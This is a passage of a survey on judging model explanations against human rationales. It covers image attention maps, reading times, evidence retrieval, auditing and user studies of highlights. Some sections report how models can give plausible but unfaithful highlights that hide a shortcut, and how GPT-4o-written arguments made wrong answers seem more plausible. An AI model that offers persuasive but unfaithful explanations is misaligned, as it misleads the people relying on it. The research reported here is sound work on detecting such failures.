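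HINT uses Das and colleagues' human maps to train a model to give more weight to the regions that people uncovered. It had improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2 considerably, apparently because the models had learned to use the right part of the picture. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted maps, which favour the regions people left blurred, and with random maps. They also tried a penalty that uses no maps and pushes the model to score every answer zero. The table shows accuracy in percent. VQAv2 is an ordinary dataset whose common answers are the same in training and testing.

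| Training | VQA-CPv2, training data | VQA-CPv2, test data | VQAv2, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| Inverted human maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| Random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
| New random maps in each pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Zero-score penalty on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Training on human, inverted or random maps raised accuracy on the VQA-CPv2 test data by about eight points, and the differences between the kinds of map were not statistically significant. The version trained on human maps and the versions trained on other maps were both right or both wrong on about 90% of the test questions.

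Accuracy on the training data fell in every case. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training target simply disrupts what the model has learned about common answers. That helps when the common answers change and hurts when they don't, which fits the lower scores on VQAv2. A second method, which used people's written explanations to choose the regions, showed the same pattern.

The human maps did have some effect on which regions the model used. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three that people found most relevant. The model trained on human maps did better by this measure than the models trained on other maps, but only 29.8% of its correct answers were properly grounded. If the team had reported only the gain in accuracy, or only the improved match with people, readers could reasonably have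 concluded that the model now answered for the same reasons people do.

Human maps aren't always interchangeable with random ones. When Linsley and colleagues trained a network with built-in attention on ClickMe maps, its error rate fell from 53.9% to 49.3%. It also did better than a control version trained on rough boxes, which contain the object but don't show which parts of it people chose, so the detail in the human maps seems to have helped. Random maps are a more basic control because they test whether the model needs any human information at all.

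### Following a reader's eyes

Researchers can also track people's eyes as they read and use the time spent on each word in place of highlights, so readers don't have to decide how much to mark. But readers have to look at most of a sentence to understand it, and they look longer at long or unfamiliar words whether or not those words support the label. Someone reading "The plot drags but the lead actress is absolutely superb" would look at "plot drags" and might pause at "but", though neither is a reason to call the review positive. Readers choose highlights as evidence after understanding the sentence, whereas reading times also include the work of understanding it. This makes reading times a questionable substitute for finding which words justify a label. They may be better suited to a comparison with how a model processes a sentence, although a model doesn't need to spend longer on a word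 because it is long.

### What is peculiar to images

Many of the difficulties with images also arise with text. People given a different task mark different areas, just as annotators given a different instruction mark different words. It is also unclear how much people should mark. Das and colleagues give the example of asking which animal is shown in a picture of a cat. Any region that contains the cat is enough to answer, however large, so two sound maps can differ greatly in size.

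The smallest sufficient region is harder to find in a picture than in a sentence. Deleting "superb" from a review removes a definite piece of evidence, whereas people could black out a few random pixels of a cat in a photo, then a few more, and still be able to answer a question about it. Das and colleagues therefore consider defining the necessary evidence in pixels an ill-posed problem, and ask what larger, meaningful unit should replace them. Parts such as ears and paws are one possibility, but someone would have to decide where each part ends.

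A region also contains several kinds of evidence. If a person and a saliency map both mark the cat's head, the person may have recognised its shape while the network responded to the texture of its fur. The two maps would match, but the network might still fail on a drawing of a cat. Words have a milder version of this problem, since a classifier may respond to "superb" without treating it as praise. For pictures, researchers can change one property at a time to see which one affects the prediction. For example, they can give the cat another animal's fur while keeping its outline, then check whether the prediction follows the shape or the texture.

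## What can a match with human rationales legitimately show?

A high match score shows that an explanation marks much the same words or image regions as people did. Any further conclusion depends on the purpose of the comparison. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility as separate qualities of an explanation. Overlap with human rationales doesn't directly measure utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve a goal, such as deciding when to trust a model.

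### Finding evidence as a task

A fact-checking system may have to return the sentences that support or refute a claim as part of its answer. Human rationales can then serve as correct answers, much as labels do. The system succeeds if it finds the right sentences, so we can score it without assuming anything about how the model reasons.

People who use such systems do want the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 crowd workers eight claims each. Every claim came with a language model's verdict, its certainty and two source documents, and participants either used the verdict or asked for more research. They reported relying on the documents in 67.8% of decisions, more than on any other information, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim.

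The score is fair only if the reference allows for every acceptable answer, for example when two sentences each refute the claim. Researchers can list several acceptable sets of sentences, or ask people to judge any sentence the model returns that annotators didn't mark. Each set also has to be sufficient on its own, unlike the FEVER rationale that left out the title of Puff Daddy's album.

A good score shows that the system can find evidence, but its verdict may not depend on that evidence. One component could find the sentences while another predicts the verdict from the wording of the claim.

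### The case for a benchmark

Schlegel and colleagues propose adding human rationales to benchmarks for text classification in general. They argue that researchers optimise whatever a benchmark measures. Most benchmarks measure only accuracy, and classifiers have learned to score well on them by using misleading patterns. They would therefore test whether a classifier can reproduce both the labels and the human rationales. They reason that this is harder than labelling alone, and that a system has to understand something before it can explain it. They also cite studies in which models that learned to predict and explain together relied less on misleading patterns.

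This is a good defence of human rationales as a test of ability. A classifier that can't find sensible evidence for its labels deserves further investigation. But as with any model trained on human rationales, good highlights don't show that the classifier chose its labels for the right reasons. Schlegel and colleagues accept that overlap scores measure plausibility and not faithfulness. They point out that someone might find an explanation of why a claim is misleading plausible and faithful, yet share the claim anyway. They propose using overlap scores in the short term and, in the longer term, measures based on how people respond to explanations.

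### Auditing a model

Auditors can use human rationales to decide which predictions to investigate, provided the explanation method has already passed a separate test of faithfulness, such as finding planted shortcuts. If the explanation and the human rationale differ, the model may have used a shortcut or the annotator may have missed some evidence. Auditors can test the first possibility by changing the suspicious words and checking whether the prediction changes.

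In the Wikipedia comment, the annotator missed evidence by overlooking a second insult. An explanation that marked that insult would have lost precision, although the mistake was in the human rationale.

Annotators may overlook evidence that seems to support the wrong label. In product reviews, for example, the word "problems" can predict a positive label, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none.

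A comparison with human rationales would miss other signals entirely. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined models like Lei and colleagues', which predict using only the words they select, so researchers usually call their highlights faithful. They trained a separate classifier to guess such a model's decisions on IMDB film reviews from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For Lei and colleagues' model, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

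The positions therefore contained information about the decision, although this doesn't prove that the predictor used it. An auditor comparing the selected words with a human rationale might notice nothing wrong, since each word could look like a reasonable choice.

A close match is especially weak evidence when the model has learned to imitate human highlights. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector, the part of the model that chooses the highlight, has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews. It has also learned to choose what people choose, and people wouldn't give the country as a reason, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which answers "negative". The highlight looks just like a human one, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change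 the prediction.

### How readers interpret highlights

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) warns that techniques for auditing and debugging a model don't automatically work as explanations for the people who use its predictions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even a faithful highlight can mislead, because readers make assumptions about why the words were marked. They point to a 1944 experiment in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes, and expect people to do the same with models. One reader might take a highlight as a summary the model made before deciding, containing everything it needed, while another might take it as evidence the model picked afterwards to support its decision.

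How people interpret a highlight matters when they act on it. Someone who disputes a decision because the model "wrongly ignored" a passage is assuming that unmarked words had no influence. A developer who sees sensible words marked next to a wrong prediction may think the model used the right words but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the way the model produced it fits what readers take it to mean. A match with human rationales can't establish alignment, because the same words could serve as a summary or as supporting evidence.

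They also see an ethical issue in pursuing plausibility for its own sake. The reader wants to understand the decision, but a system designed to be plausible serves to persuade the reader that the decision is right. They compare a plausible explanation of a wrong decision to a lie rather than an innocent mistake.

In their remedy, the model first predicts from the full text. A selector then looks for words that alone lead the same model to the same prediction, and readers can take these words as supporting evidence. The guarantee is modest because "disappointed", in the review above, would pass the check if the model classifies that word alone as negative, even if "Iran" decided the prediction for the full text. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such a highlight doesn't include everything the model used, so readers need to know this too.

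The way highlights look also affects how people read them. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that word length, sentence length and seeing many explanations all change how important people think a marked word is. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* that the marking of neighbouring words also matters. Overlap scores don't measure these effects.

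### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, tested highlights from a model that had already matched human annotations of personal attacks well. They asked 480 crowd workers to predict what share of other people would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, choosing one of four ranges. Each worker judged 48 comments.

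The team deliberately included many comments that the model misjudged, and the model chose the right range for only 37.5% of the sample. If the model had been more accurate than people, any explanation that persuaded people to agree with it would have raised their accuracy. The table gives the results for four of the six groups, with 80 workers in each.

| Help given | Accuracy | Agreement with model | Toxic comments missed | Seconds per comment |
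|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. People also took longer because they had the prediction to consider. Adding highlights removed that extra time but had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement. People who saw highlights without a prediction missed more toxic comments than people with no help, presumably because they paid less attention to the unmarked text. They also called fewer harmless comments toxic.

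Highlights based on a simple list of toxic keywords did about as well as the neural model's, with an accuracy of 51.8% when people also saw the prediction. The team planned the study to detect a five-percentage-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2022) tested whether explanations help people understand a classifier by asking participants to edit texts to lower its confidence. Popular explanations of BERT's individual predictions helped no more than no explanation. Participants did better when they saw the word weights of a simple model trained to imitate BERT across many texts. A human rationale for one text can't provide such general information about a model.

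Written explanations have worked better in some tasks. *BiasX* (2023), a study with over 450 participants, found that written explanations of the prejudice a post implies helped moderators recognise subtle toxicity. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw a language model's explanations accepted 89.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. This was the best result among the kinds of help tested.

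*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model regardless of whether it was right. Warren and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on reliance. Participants used incorrect verdicts 39.5% of the time when an explanation justified the verdict, 32.1% when it described the model's uncertainty and 35.5% when there was no explanation. All participants could open the source documents, which may have weakened the explanations' effect. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an earlier study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while checkable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

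These studies test different tasks and forms of explanation, so they don't show that highlights are always useless. To justify overlap as a measure of usefulness, researchers would need to give people explanations that match human rationales to different degrees and find that closer matches lead to better decisions. Evidence that people prefer the highlights of a model trained on human rationales isn't enough.

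A good argument can also change what people find plausible. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, took 100 commonsense questions from two datasets, with one correct and one incorrect answer to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against every answer. Participants rated how plausible the answers were, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and the team compared these ratings with earlier ones from other people who had not seen any arguments.

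Arguments in favour raised the average rating of incorrect answers by 0.47 points on one dataset and 0.45 on the other. They lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious may make people doubt it. Arguments against correct answers had the largest effect, lowering their ratings by 1.39 and 1.08 points.

The study shows that a language model can make wrong answers seem more likely, even on common-sense questions where people shouldn't need its help. It doesn't test plausibility in the sense used for rationales, because participants rated answers rather than explanations of a model's decision. A researcher who wants to know whether explanations help people has to measure the decisions those people make, including when the model is wrong.

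### When people can't supply a reference

For some tasks, people don't know which evidence to mark. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of authorship attribution, where a program identifies who wrote a text. Successful methods rely on small differences in how often writers use short sequences of letters or common words such as "the". People find these differences hard to detect, which is one reason to use a computer for the task.

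When the task is to identify who wrote a text, an annotator who was told the author's name could highlight a favourite topic or an unusual phrase. A program that correctly relied on how often "the" appears would match this highlight poorly. Even a perfect annotator would struggle to mark that evidence, because it is the word's frequency and not any single occurrence. Researchers can instead change the frequency of common words and see whether the prediction changes, or plant a known pattern in the training data and check whether the explanation finds it.

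### What to report

Herrewijnen and colleagues advise researchers to say why, and for what purpose, they treat particular human rationales as gold. They also recommend precise instructions and accounting for differences in form and exhaustiveness when comparing rationales. Chiang and Lee want researchers to describe the annotation process completely, including how they chose annotators, because high approval ratings hadn't kept careless workers out of their own study.

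The table combines these recommendations with checks that DeYoung and colleagues and others have used.

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The full instructions, any worked examples, and how annotators were chosen | These can change the highlights, and sometimes which explanation method scores best. |
| Whether people marked words, phrases or sentences | A word-level explanation scores poorly against whole sentences even if it picks the right words. |
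| Whether people had to mark all the evidence | If they didn't, the score may count valid extra evidence as an error. |
| The number of annotators per text, and how their highlights were combined | One person's habits can bias the reference, and a majority vote can favour a different explanation from the union. |
| How well people match each other, on the same measure as the model | A score well below 1 may be close to the level of human agreement. |
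| The score of random highlights | Longer human highlights raise every method's score, including that of a useless one. |
| A separate test of faithfulness | An explanation can match people closely and still misdescribe the model. |
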